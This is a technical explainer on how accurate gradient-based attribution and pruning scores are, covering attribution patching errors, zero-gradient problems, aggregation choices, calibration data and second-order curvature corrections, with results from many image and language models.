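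Their 2019 experiments also show that the gate's position matters a lot. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map to a standard spread over the current batch of images and then applies a learned scale and shift. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, the correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.96 with the gate after this step and 0.28 with the gate before it. This is probably because batch normalisation undoes any moderate scaling. Multiplying a map by 0.9 has almost no effect once normalisation restores its spread, so the gate's derivative is close to zero, even though a gate of exactly 0 removes the map.

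### Estimated and exact values in language models

In interpretability research, Syed and colleagues compared values more directly, using a four-layer transformer that completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside Python functions. For every edge, they plotted the exact effect of patching against the first-order score and fitted a straight line. The line fit poorly, accounting for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

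These results show large errors on individual edges, but the slope of 0.531 doesn't by itself show that the scores are generally too large. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so the scores and the exact effects must have had almost the same spread. Scatter alone is then enough to bring the slope down to about a half. A line fitted the other way round, to predict scores from exact effects, would also have a slope of about 0.5, and would suggest that the scores are half as large as they should be.

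Some edges had scores that were far too high. Syed and colleagues took one of them and moved its activation gradually from its current value to its value on the contrasting prompt. The logit difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight line along the initial slope ended well above the true value. Two more outliers showed the same pattern, both of them edges from the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and their positions at the model's input. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. Exact patching never creates such an average because it switches directly to the contrasting value, but the gradient describes the first small step toward one.

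Zhang and Wang measured errors on a larger scale, for attention heads in open models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three tasks: the John and Mary task, completing a fact, and a "greater-than" task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. For each of fourteen model-task pairs, they took the five heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of their scores, and divided by the difference between the highest and lowest exact effects. An error of 20% on this measure may therefore be more or less than 20% of a given head's own effect.

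| Task | Models tested | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 5 | 15–22% |
| Greater-than | 4 | 7–44% |
| Completing a fact | 5 | 42–69% |

The lowest error comes from Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, but Zhang and Wang note that the task needs a two-digit number to be a single token and that Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers. The next lowest error is 15%.

Larger models didn't have consistently smaller errors. On factual prompts, the error was 52% for Gemma-2-2B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. On the John and Mary task, it was 18% for GPT-2, the smallest model, and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. The task seems to matter more than model size, although the contrasting prompts also differed between tasks. For the John and Mary task, Zhang and Wang swapped a name, which leaves a natural sentence. For the other two tasks, they replaced one token with a random one, which may push the model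 into more unusual states.

Errors for typical heads were much smaller, with a median relative error over all heads and prompts of between 4% and 7% in the four models for which Zhang and Wang reported it. The two measures have different denominators, but the gap is so large that the most important heads probably also had the worst estimates. An average over all components can therefore make attribution patching look more reliable than it is for the components a researcher wants to study.

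### What makes the error larger or smaller

The relative error of a first-order score should grow with the size of the displacement, δ. For a single number, the score is f′·δ and the leading omitted Taylor term is ½·f″·δ², so the relative error is roughly f″·δ/(2f′), which doubles when δ doubles.

In a language model, large components tend to produce large displacements. Zhang and Wang measured the median relative error for several kinds of component:

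| Component | Models | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4 | 4–7% |
| Neuron's output | 2 | 4–6% |
| Neuron's summed input | 3 | 33–35% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 1 | 46% |
| Residual stream | 2 | 42–45% |

An MLP layer's output combines the contributions of thousands of neurons, and the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added to it. Replacing either one changes the inputs of later layers much more than replacing a single neuron does. These measurements suggest that the first-order score is a poor estimate of the effect of removing a whole layer. However, they cover only three fairly small models, and they don't directly measure the effect of deleting a layer because the replacement values come from a contrasting input.

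The effect of removing a single neuron can be very nearly linear. Zhang and colleagues summed the absolute errors over all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, and the total was between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total absolute effect, depending on the task. For Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was below 2% in four of six combinations of model and task. In the other two, replacing the scores of just 16 neurons with exact measurements brought it below 2%. These errors are far smaller than the 61% error for the top five heads on factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, although the measures and prompts differ. A neuron contributes only a small part of its layer's output, so later layers plausibly respond to its removal almost linearly.

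A neuron's summed input is also a single number, so its error of about a third needs another explanation. The neuron's output is a nonlinear function of this sum. Replacing the sum with its value on another prompt has exactly the same effect as replacing the output with its value on that prompt, because the later layers receive the same number either way, but the scores can still differ. Suppose a ReLU neuron's sum changes from −1 to 3, so its output changes from 0 to 3, and the gradient at the output is 0.2. The output's score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, while the sum's score is zero because ReLU is flat at −1.

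For a neuron, a researcher can avoid much of the error simply by scoring the output instead of the sum. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for the sums and 4% for the outputs. Only the neuron's nonlinear function separates its sum from its output, so this difference is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's broader claim that attribution patching's errors come mainly from the later network rather than the component's own nonlinear function. They also tested neurons' sums in the model's last layer, which has almost no network after it, and still found errors of 33–41%.

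Queries and keys have a similar problem. An attention head compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights. Kramár and colleagues plotted exact ranks against first-order ranks for components of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. Many components that mattered a lot had low first-order scores, and most of these were queries and keys. Softmax can be very flat at the current value, so the gradient can poorly predict the effect of a large change.

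The choice of metric affected the error less than the type of component did. Zhang and Wang tested the same 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M with five metrics. The median error was 33% for the raw logit of the correct token, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for the token's log-probability, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gave the same result as log-probability because it is the log-probability with the sign reversed. Plain probability also gave 41%, but that agreement depends on the effects being small. A probability can't exceed 1, so for larger effects it would flatten out where a logit would not.

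The replacement value affects the first-order score's error mainly through how far it moves the activation. On the John and Mary task, GPT-2's median error was 13% when Zhang and Wang replaced heads' outputs with zero and 5% when they used values from other prompts. In Pythia-410M, the errors were 9% with zero and 13% with other prompts. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, they were 19% and 17%. The largest error, 43%, came from a run on Pythia-1B in which a random replacement token moved the activations unusually far. In the same model, zero and values from other prompts gave errors of 14% and 13%. Since no replacement value is shown to be safe in general, a researcher should check how far the chosen value moves the activation.

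### Why a ranking can be good when the values are poor

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so inaccurate scores can still rank components correctly. Suppose four heads have exact effects of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and first-order scores of 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.9. The most important head's score is more than 60% too low, but the ranking is correct. The ranking also stays correct under any other error that shrinks large effects more than small ones without changing their order.

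Errors that many components share are also harmless to a ranking. If every score is too high by 0.02, the order of the signed scores doesn't change, and ranking by absolute value misorders only components with very small effects. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in two Qwen models came close to this pattern. After averaging over prompts, most attention heads had errors of the same sign, so the absolute value of the average signed error was 81–96% of the average absolute error.

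First-order scores are also more likely to rank components correctly when effects vary widely in size. If one component's effect is a thousand times larger than another's, even a tenfold error won't reverse their order. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. If components like these have far larger effects than the rest, they can stay at the top of the ranking even when their scores are badly wrong.

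Zhang and Wang compared rankings as well as values, using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of heads that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 over seven model-task combinations, so the score ordered between about 68% and 86% of pairs correctly. More accurate values did not always come with more accurate rankings. The correlation was highest for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, where the top-five error was 52%, and lowest for Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task, where the top-five error was only 22%.

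The overall correlation is also a poor guide to whether the score finds the most important heads. For each prompt, Zhang and Wang counted how many of the five heads with the largest exact effects were also among the five with the largest scores. The overlap averaged 82% for Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task, where the correlation was low, and 47% for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, where it was high. This is partly because Kendall's correlation gives every pair of heads equal weight. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, and if most of them do almost nothing on this task, ranking them in the wrong order lowers the correlation without affecting the top five. The correlation can also be high even if the rankings on individual prompts are unreliable, because Zhang and Wang averaged each head's scores over all prompts before calculating it.

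Errors in the scores of components that do almost nothing are mostly harmless, but a single error near the top of the ranking can matter a great deal. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, one head had an exact effect of 0.765 but a score of 0.174, less than a quarter of the true value. This head, which earlier work had identified as part of the circuit, ranked seventh of the model's 144 heads by exact effect but 27th by score. The 20 heads with the highest scores included 19 of the 20 with the largest exact effects. The only one missing was this head.

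## Zero gradients and averaging over examples

A first-order score based on the average training loss is least useful after training, which is when researchers usually prune a network. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss reaches a local minimum, where its derivative with respect to every weight is zero. Every weight's first-order score is therefore zero, and so is every neuron's, because a neuron's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing weights. The score can't distinguish an important neuron from a useless one, even though removing the important one would raise the loss.

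Weight decay, a common training technique, makes these scores nonzero. It adds a penalty of ½λw² to the loss for each weight w, where λ is a small constant. Training then settles where the gradient of the original loss L cancels the gradient of the penalty, at ∂L/∂w = −λw, so the score for setting w to zero is −w·∂L/∂w = λw². These scores only rank the weights by size, which a researcher can do without a gradient.

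### Scores that cancel

Suppose a model must answer yes or no to a kind of input for which "yes" is right half the time, and nothing in the input reveals which. The best it can do is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0. Suppose also that one component adds 0.8 to this logit and the rest of the network subtracts 0.8. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. Its derivative with respect to the logit is −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no. Removing the component changes the logit by −0.8, which gives scores of +0.4 and −0.4. The probability of "yes" actually falls to 0.31, with these effects on the loss:

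| | Answer is yes | Answer is no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score | +0.400 | −0.400 | 0 |
| Exact removal effect | +0.478 | −0.322 | +0.078 |

Each score is a fair estimate for its own example, though it is too low by 0.078. The scores cancel in the average and the 0.078 error remains, so the first-order term leaves out the whole effect on the average loss.

The gradient can also be close to zero on every example separately, and keeping positive and negative scores from cancelling doesn't solve that. For this loss, the derivative with respect to the right answer's logit is that answer's probability minus 1. An example with a probability of 0.6 gives −0.4, and one with 0.995 gives −0.005, so the poorly fitted example counts 80 times as much. When Molchanov and colleagues computed their oracle for VGG-16 on birds, the training loss was 0.00461, the same as if the network gave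 the right species a probability of 0.995 on every image.

### Changing the error function

Mozer and Smolensky ran into the second problem in 1988. They trained their networks on the squared difference between output and target, whose slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target. They therefore measured relevance with the absolute difference, whose slope stays the same size however small the error is. This required a separate backward pass, because training still used the squared difference.

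They demonstrated the difference on a task with four on/off inputs, A to D. The output should be on when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. The trained network used one hidden unit for the rule about A and B and another for the exception. The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, so it should be far more relevant. Averaged over 100 runs, the absolute error gave relevances of 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. The squared error ranked them in the wrong order, at 0.029 and 0.033. The network always learned the exception last, so that case had the largest remaining error and contributed most to the total.

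Changing the error function removes only one source of flatness. In the test where the first of four inputs determined the answer, removing that input raised the error by 5.36, but its estimated relevance was 0.46. The output unit's activation function is nearly flat close to its limits of −1 and 1, where the targets lay, and this probably explains much of the gap. The derivatives also fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky smoothed them with a running average that gave the newest value a weight of 0.2.

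### Networks that haven't reached a minimum

Le Cun and colleagues assumed the first-order term was zero and ranked weights by the curvature term. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, objected that modern networks often don't satisfy this assumption. Researchers commonly stop training early to avoid overfitting, which leaves a nonzero gradient. Pruning also moves the network away from its minimum, so the assumption fails after the first round of removals unless they retrain it.

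Laurent and colleagues ranked weights by the absolute value of weight times average gradient, a score that is zero for every weight at an exact minimum. They removed between 95.6% and 98.85% of the weights of three image networks in 140 rounds, without retraining in between. The training loss changed by 1.17, 0.90 and 1.36, compared with 2.02, 1.84 and 2.23 when they removed the smallest weights. Adding a curvature term to the score improved the results only a little. But the networks were away from their minimum in all but the first round, so this isn't good evidence that the gradient of a fully trained network is informative.

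### The absolute value on each example

Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term, a feature map's activation times its gradient, and changed how they averaged it. They agreed with Le Cun and colleagues that its average tends to zero, but pointed out that it still varies between examples. They therefore took its absolute value on each example before averaging. In the yes/no example, this gives 0.4 instead of 0.

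They supported this choice with a result about the normal distribution. If y is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

E|y| = 2∫₀^∞ y · exp(−y²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dy = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

Molchanov and colleagues describe E|y| as proportional to the variance of y, but by the formula it is proportional to the standard deviation. The error doesn't affect rankings, because components rank in the same order by either measure.

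The assumption that y is normal matters more. Molchanov and colleagues state only that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution, which doesn't make y normal. When a feature map is zero everywhere for an image, y is exactly zero, and this happens for many maps on many images. Images that the network fits well also give values near zero, while a few difficult images can give large values.

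E|y| can differ tenfold between components whose scores have the same mean and standard deviation. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, E|y| is 0.32 if the scores are normally distributed, 0.40 if they are +0.4 on half the examples and −0.4 on the other half, and 0.04 if they are zero on 99% of examples and +4 or −4 equally often on the rest. It is therefore lowest for the component that matters a great deal on a few examples. Taking the absolute value prevents cancellation whatever the distribution, but it doesn't in general measure the spread of the scores.

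### Squaring and curvature

In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues squared the score instead. If the mean of y is zero, the average of y² is the variance by definition, with no need for a normal distribution. They also connected this average to the Fisher information matrix, a standard quantity in statistics. For a model that gives each possible answer t a probability p(t), the matrix is

F = E[∇log p(t) · ∇log p(t)ᵀ],

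where the average is over answers drawn from the model's own probabilities.

The Fisher matrix F connects first derivatives to curvature. If the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right, F equals the average Hessian of the loss with respect to the model's logits. In the yes/no example, the average of y² is 0.16, so the second-order Taylor term is half of that, 0.08. The exact change in average loss is 0.078. The squared scores therefore recover nearly all of the effect that averaging the signed scores removed.

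This agreement depends on how well the model's probabilities match the answers. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.995 on every training example and is never wrong. For a component that contributes s to the right answer's logit, the squared score is (0.005s)² = 0.000025s². Drawing answers from the model's own probabilities would give 0.995 × 0.005 × s², or about 0.005s², which is about 200 times larger. So when a model fits its training set closely, the squared score can greatly underestimate the curvature.

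### Divergence from the intact model

In interpretability, a zero gradient can come from the metric itself. Conmy and colleagues recommended using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with ACDC. This metric compares the intact model's probabilities p(t) for the next token with the probabilities q(t) after a removal:

D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)).

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so the intact model is at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. Differentiating D gives the same result. At q = p, the derivative is minus the sum of the derivatives of all the probabilities, and that sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching then gives every edge a score of zero.

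Taking absolute values or squares doesn't help here, because the gradient is zero on every prompt, not just on average. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference, which is the same kind of remedy as Mozer and Smolensky's change of error function. But a logit difference ignores changes in the logits of all other tokens. On one of the three tasks they tested, ACDC with KL divergence recovered the known circuit better than edge attribution patching did.

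Another way to avoid the problem is to start from the corrupted run and measure its divergence from the clean run. The two runs give different probabilities, so the divergence isn't at its minimum and its gradient is generally nonzero.

A researcher who wants to start from the intact model can use the next term of the expansion. Laurent and colleagues give the identity in an appendix: the Fisher matrix is the Hessian of the KL divergence at the intact model, so for a small displacement δ

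D ≈ ½·δᵀFδ.

One could estimate this without forming F by sampling tokens from the intact model's output, computing the first-order score for each token's log-probability, and taking half the mean of the squared scores. Each sampled token would need its own backward pass.

Laurent and colleagues also used the identity to reinterpret Optimal Brain Damage. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with an approximation that equals the Fisher matrix for networks that output probabilities. If they also drop the gradient term, they estimate the divergence from the intact network rather than the change in loss. The divergence weights the changes by the network's own probabilities instead of the correct labels. In the yes/no example, both quantities are 0.078.

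### Dropping the sign before or after averaging

A researcher can take the absolute value of a component's average effect, or average the absolute effects on individual examples. In the yes/no example, the exact results are 0.078 and 0.4. The first measures the change in average performance, and the second how much removing the component changes the loss on a typical example. A head that favours whichever name comes first in a prompt might help on half the prompts and hurt on the other half, so it would have almost no average effect but large effects on individual prompts.

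Molchanov and colleagues compared two exact rankings on VGG-16, one signed (oracle-loss) and one unsigned (oracle-abs). Both use the change in loss averaged over examples, and oracle-abs takes the absolute value only after averaging. When they removed maps in a fixed order without retraining, the unsigned ranking gave better accuracy, which they attribute to large changes in either direction accumulating and making the network unstable. But the loss started at 0.00461 and can't fall below zero, so no single removal could have lowered it by more than that. The reductions could have been large only compared with the near-zero changes from removing many other maps.

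This result supports taking the absolute value after averaging over examples, but it doesn't test taking it before averaging, as the first-order score does. That score could rank maps differently from oracle-abs even if its estimate for every example were perfect.

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues compared squaring each image's gradient with squaring the average gradient of a small batch. Their clearest result comes from gates placed before batch normalisation. Batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of a whole feature map, so the gradients of the images in a batch add up to almost zero at any stage of training. Across the layers of ResNet-18, the rank correlation with exact effects was 0.30 for scores from batch gradients and 0.90 for scores from individual gradients.

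With gates after batch normalisation, individual gradients had no consistent advantage. The correlation across layers was 0.92 either way. Within the layers of the ImageNet networks, individual gradients did worse for ResNet-101 (0.82 against 0.87) and VGG11-BN (0.80 against 0.97) but better for DenseNet-201 (0.90 against 0.85). Molchanov and colleagues suspect this is because their method for individual gradients also added up the contributions within a feature map differently.

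Another possible reason is that averaging scores over a batch before squaring gives the mean effect more weight. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected square of a batch average is μ² + σ²/B, where B is the number of examples in the batch. With μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.4, the variance term makes up 98% of this value for single examples but only half for batches of 64. The exact effects in this comparison were squared changes in average loss, so giving μ more weight could help whenever μ isn't zero.

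Kramár and colleagues use both orders. They define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect over prompt pairs, but estimate it by averaging absolute first-order scores. They do this because inaccurate scores of opposite sign could cancel and hide an important component. To see how often exact effects cancel, they computed

1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|,

which is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the yes/no example it is about 0.8. They report that cancellation is frequent on the John and Mary task, but didn't test how much their averaging method improves the results. Its main cost is false alarms, which exact patching can rule out. It also can't prevent cancellation within a single prompt, where a component's effects along different paths may have opposite signs.

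### Calibration data for language models

Researchers who prune a large language model often can't use its training data, so they compute scores on a small set of other texts, called calibration data. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, argued that this makes the first-order term useful. Training brings the average gradient close to zero on the training data, but the weights aren't optimal for other text, so a gradient remains. They used the first-order term to choose which linked groups of weights to remove, where a group might be all the weights of an attention head.

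The argument is sound, but it may not be the main reason their gradients were non-zero. They used ten passages of 128 tokens from BookCorpus. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averages to zero over the whole training set, but not necessarily over ten passages from it. If a weight's scores are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected absolute value of their average over ten passages is 0.80σ/√10, or about 0.25σ. Ten passages from the training data would therefore also have given non-zero gradients.

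The first version of the paper compares ways to combine scores over the weights in a group, rather than over examples. Ma and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, without retraining. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better, and accuracy is averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Perplexity on WikiText2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 12.6 | 63.3% |
| Absolute score of each weight | 19.1 | 56.7% |
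| Squared score of each weight | 20.9 | 52.9% |
| Signed scores added within each weight vector | 22.3 | 53.3% |
| Random removal | 27.5 | 52.7% |

Adding signed scores gives the correct first-order estimate for removing a whole vector, but adding absolute values worked better, possibly because of sampling noise. If each weight's average gradient is mostly noise, a signed sum is mostly noise too, but the sum of thousands of absolute values is a fairly stable measure of how much the scores vary.

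The formula in the first version squares the same average gradient that the absolute score uses, so the two scores rank individual weights identically. They differ only in how much the largest scores count in a group's total. In the final version, Ma and colleagues squared each passage's gradient separately, and accuracy with their second-order score was 56.8%. They also corrected the sign of the second-order term, so the change in averaging may not be the only reason for the improvement.

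Squares sometimes work better than absolute values. *PIP* (2025) compared ways of aggregating gradients for language-model pruning and got the best overall results with the square root of the sum of squares, ahead of the sum of absolute values and the largest value.

*Beyond Size* (Das and Ranjan, 2023) pruned using normalised gradients from a few calibration samples. This method clearly outperformed both pruning by weight size and Wanda, which uses weights and activations but no gradients, and it performed about as well as SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that switching between two 16-bit number formats, which slightly changes the rounding of the weights, could drastically change the outcome of gradient pruning.

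The argument for unfamiliar calibration data conflicts with common practice. According to *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024), leading methods calibrated on C4, a large collection of web text. This makes sense if the model trained on C4 and the aim is to preserve what it learned. Unfamiliar text may leave a larger gradient, but the scores then estimate how a removal affects the model on that text. This is useful when the intended task is known. *GradPruner* (2026), for example, computes importance from the first 1% of fine-tuning on the new task, while the loss is still falling sharply.

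There may be no single best kind of calibration text for pruning a general-purpose model. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared 15 sources of calibration data. Text that was harder for the model to predict tended to preserve more general ability but less ability in mathematics and coding. Averaging scores across benchmarks had hidden this trade-off and made pruning look insensitive to the choice of data.

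## Adding the second-order term

The first-order score uses only the slope of the metric at the intact network. Its error is everything that follows in the Taylor expansion:

Δ − gᵀδ = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder.

We can compute the curvature term ½·δᵀHδ from the intact network. The remainder depends on how much the curvature changes on the way to the replacement value. Zhang and Wang show that if the Hessian at a distance d along the path differs from its starting value by at most L·d, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the displacement. Halving the displacement halves the first-order score, divides the curvature term by four and divides the bound on the remainder by eight.

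In the two-neuron example, setting h1 from 2 to zero had an exact effect of −0.117 and a first-order score of −0.037. The second derivative of M with respect to h1 is −exp(−4), or −0.018, so the curvature term is ½ × (−0.018) × (−2)² = −0.037. Adding this to the first-order score gives −0.073, which removes a little under half of the error. The rest remains because the curve bends more sharply as h1 falls.

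### Optimal Brain Damage

Pruning researchers used curvature before they had much interest in the slope. When several weights change at once, the change in the loss is

Σ gₖδₖ + ½·Σ Hₖₖδₖ² + ½·Σ Hⱼₖδⱼδₖ + remainder,

where the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. Le Cun and colleagues reduced this to its second sum with three assumptions:

- Training has converged to a minimum, so every gₖ is zero (the "extremal" approximation).
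- Deleting several weights has the same effect as adding up their separate effects, so the terms for pairs vanish (the "diagonal" approximation).
- The loss is nearly quadratic over the change, so the remainder is negligible (the "quadratic" approximation).

Deleting weight k means δₖ = −wₖ, which leaves the score they called the weight's saliency:

sₖ = ½·Hₖₖ·wₖ².

At a minimum of the loss, no Hₖₖ is negative, so the formula never predicts that a deletion will lower the loss. It can also rank weights very differently than ranking by size would. A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a weight of 1 with a second derivative of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.05.

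The diagonal of the Hessian takes about as much computation as the gradient. A backward pass computes one second derivative per unit, layer by layer, and leaves out the second derivatives that relate two units. The diagonal entry for a weight is the second derivative for the unit it feeds into, multiplied by the square of the activation it passes to that unit.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the prediction on their digit recogniser by deleting weights from lowest saliency to highest and comparing the actual loss with the sum of the saliencies. The two agreed well for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the weights, and then diverged. The researchers attributed the divergence to the second and third assumptions, because interactions matter more as deletions accumulate and the later deletions involve larger weights. Deleting the lowest-saliency weights first raised the loss much less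 than deleting the smallest weights first.

The first assumption is about averages over the training set, so it doesn't carry over to activations on a single input. *HEART-VIT* (2025), a method for pruning attention heads and tokens in image transformers, scores each component separately for each input, yet drops the gradient because the model has converged. Convergence makes only the average gradient zero, as the yes/no example showed.

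### The Gauss-Newton substitute

Real networks often aren't at a minimum, and some diagonal entries of their Hessians are then negative. A common substitute avoids this. Suppose the network has one output y and the loss is ℓ(y). Applying the chain rule twice gives

d²ℓ/dw² = ℓ″(y)·(dy/dw)² + ℓ′(y)·d²y/dw².

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the first part. It needs no second derivatives of the network itself, and it can't be negative for the usual losses, because their ℓ″ is never negative. The part it drops is small when the network fits the data well, since ℓ′(y) is then close to zero. With several outputs, the same step produces a matrix G in place of H. According to Laurent and colleagues, Optimal Brain Damage used this substitute in practice, although its formulas contain H.

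The Gauss-Newton substitute accounts for the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, but not for the curvature of the outputs as functions of the component. This makes it useless for the logit difference, one of the most common interpretability metrics. A logit difference is one output minus another, so its second derivative with respect to the outputs is zero. G is therefore also zero, and all the curvature is in the term that Gauss-Newton drops.

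Even the Hessian's diagonal is hard to compute accurately for large models. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) pruned a 14-billion-parameter language model whose layers send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They judged that an accurate diagonal would take several times as much computation as their own score, the average squared gradient, and left it to future work. They acknowledge that squared gradients can be a considerably biased estimate of curvature. Their score also leaves out the size of the weights, so it has the same rescaling problem as variance-based pruning. Still, zeroing the 12 highest-scoring of 1.35 million neurons cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.9% to 0.8%.

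### Linear and quadratic criteria in pruning

In their 140-round pruning experiment, Laurent and colleagues compared four criteria: weight size, the first-order (linear) score, Optimal Brain Damage's saliency, and a quadratic criterion that adds the diagonal Gauss-Newton term to the linear score. The table gives the change in training loss without retraining, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Size | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
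|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

The quadratic criterion outperformed the linear one every time, but only by a small amount. On MNIST the gain was 0.12, which is larger than the spread between runs (standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04). On VGG11 it was 0.04, with standard deviations above 0.2. Laurent and colleagues concluded that the linear criterion performs about as well and takes less computation.

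The comparison puts Optimal Brain Damage at a disadvantage, since Le Cun and colleagues designed it for use with retraining after each round. It still matched the linear criterion on VGG11, where each of the two terms alone did about as well as both together.

Molchanov and colleagues found a clearer benefit in 2019, when they scored whole feature maps instead of single weights. They compared each score's ranking with the oracle's on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with gates placed after batch normalisation. They squared all the scores, which removed their signs.

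| Score | First convolution in each block | Second convolution in each block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.955 | 0.811 | 0.924 |
| First- and second-order | 0.968 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.855 | 0.707 | 0.901 |

Adding the second-order term reduced the share of the variation in ranks that the score leaves unexplained across all layers from about 15% (1 − 0.924²) to 8% (1 − 0.957²). Molchanov and colleagues still used only the first-order score on ImageNet, because the second derivatives didn't fit in memory, even with a diagonal Hessian.

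Optimal Brain Damage did badly when Molchanov and colleagues used it to prune this network, despite its correlation of 0.901. For pruning, they kept the sign of its scores, as the original method prescribes. Some diagonal entries of the Hessian were negative, so pruning began with maps whose removal seemed likely to lower the loss a lot, and they report that removing these maps made the network unstable. A Gauss-Newton approximation would have prevented negative scores, but they didn't test it.

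Retraining can also hide the difference. In one comparison, *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) pruned similar shares of a network with each score. After one epoch of retraining, accuracy was 87.8% with the second-order score and 86.3% with the first-order score. After three epochs, it was 87.6% with either.

*Entropy Meets Importance* argues that the second-order term is usually negligible for attention heads, based on an upper bound on the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term. The bound is proportional to the largest average head output and inversely proportional to the smallest average gradient, counting only the gradient's component along the head's output. If even one head has a gradient near zero, the bound is too large to show that the second-order term is negligible. Measurements on individual heads are more informative, and for some important heads the second-order term is larger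 than the first-order term.

### Computing the curvature along one displacement

An attention head often outputs 64 or 128 numbers, so its Hessian has thousands of entries. The correction needs only one number, δᵀHδ. The product Hδ describes how the gradient changes as the activation starts to move along δ, and automatic differentiation can compute it directly:

1. Compute the gradient g with a backward pass, and keep the record of that computation so that g can itself be differentiated.
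2. Multiply g by δ, treating δ as a constant. The result is a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number, which gives Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ and halve the result.

In the two-neuron example, g is exp(−(h1 + h2)), and multiplying it by δ = −2 gives −2·exp(−(h1 + h2)). The derivative of this product with respect to h1 is 2·exp(−4), or 0.037. Multiplying that by −2 and halving the result gives −0.037, the same curvature term as before.

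On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang timed the plain first-order score at 0.8 seconds per prompt for all components and the corrected score at 2.2 seconds. The corrected score's speed depends on computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together and then reading off each component's part. That part contains the component's interactions with every other component in the product as well as its own curvature term.

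The earlier metric, which multiplies two activations with values 2 and 3, shows the problem. The first-order score of −6 is exact for removing either activation alone, so the correction should be zero. A shared product with both displacements instead adds 3 to each score, giving estimates of −3. In real models, a component's interactions with others can be much larger than its own curvature. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for attention heads in Qwen3-8B, combining each head's interactions as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the median head, this combined value was 5.8 times the head's own curvature among 32 heads and 77 times among all 1,152.

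Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component avoids the interactions but is no longer faster than removing each component exactly. It requires at least one additional backward pass per component, whereas an exact removal requires one forward pass. When Zhang and colleagues timed both, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the exact measurements in batches and the products one at a time. Zhang and Wang describe the correction both as two backward passes per head and as two per prompt, so it is not entirely clear which quantity each of their results measures.

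### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term as a warning. Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term relative to the first-order score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|gᵀδ|).

Despite the name, a high R means the first-order score is unreliable. If R is 0.05, the largest omitted term is probably about 5% of the estimate. If R is 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it.

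R approximates the relative error of the first-order score, meaning the error divided by the score itself. How closely it does so depends on the remainder. Let

α = L‖δ‖³ / (3·|δᵀHδ|),

which is the largest possible remainder divided by the size of the curvature term. The relative error then differs from R by at most αR. If α is 0.2 and R is 0.5, the relative error is between 0.4 and 0.6.

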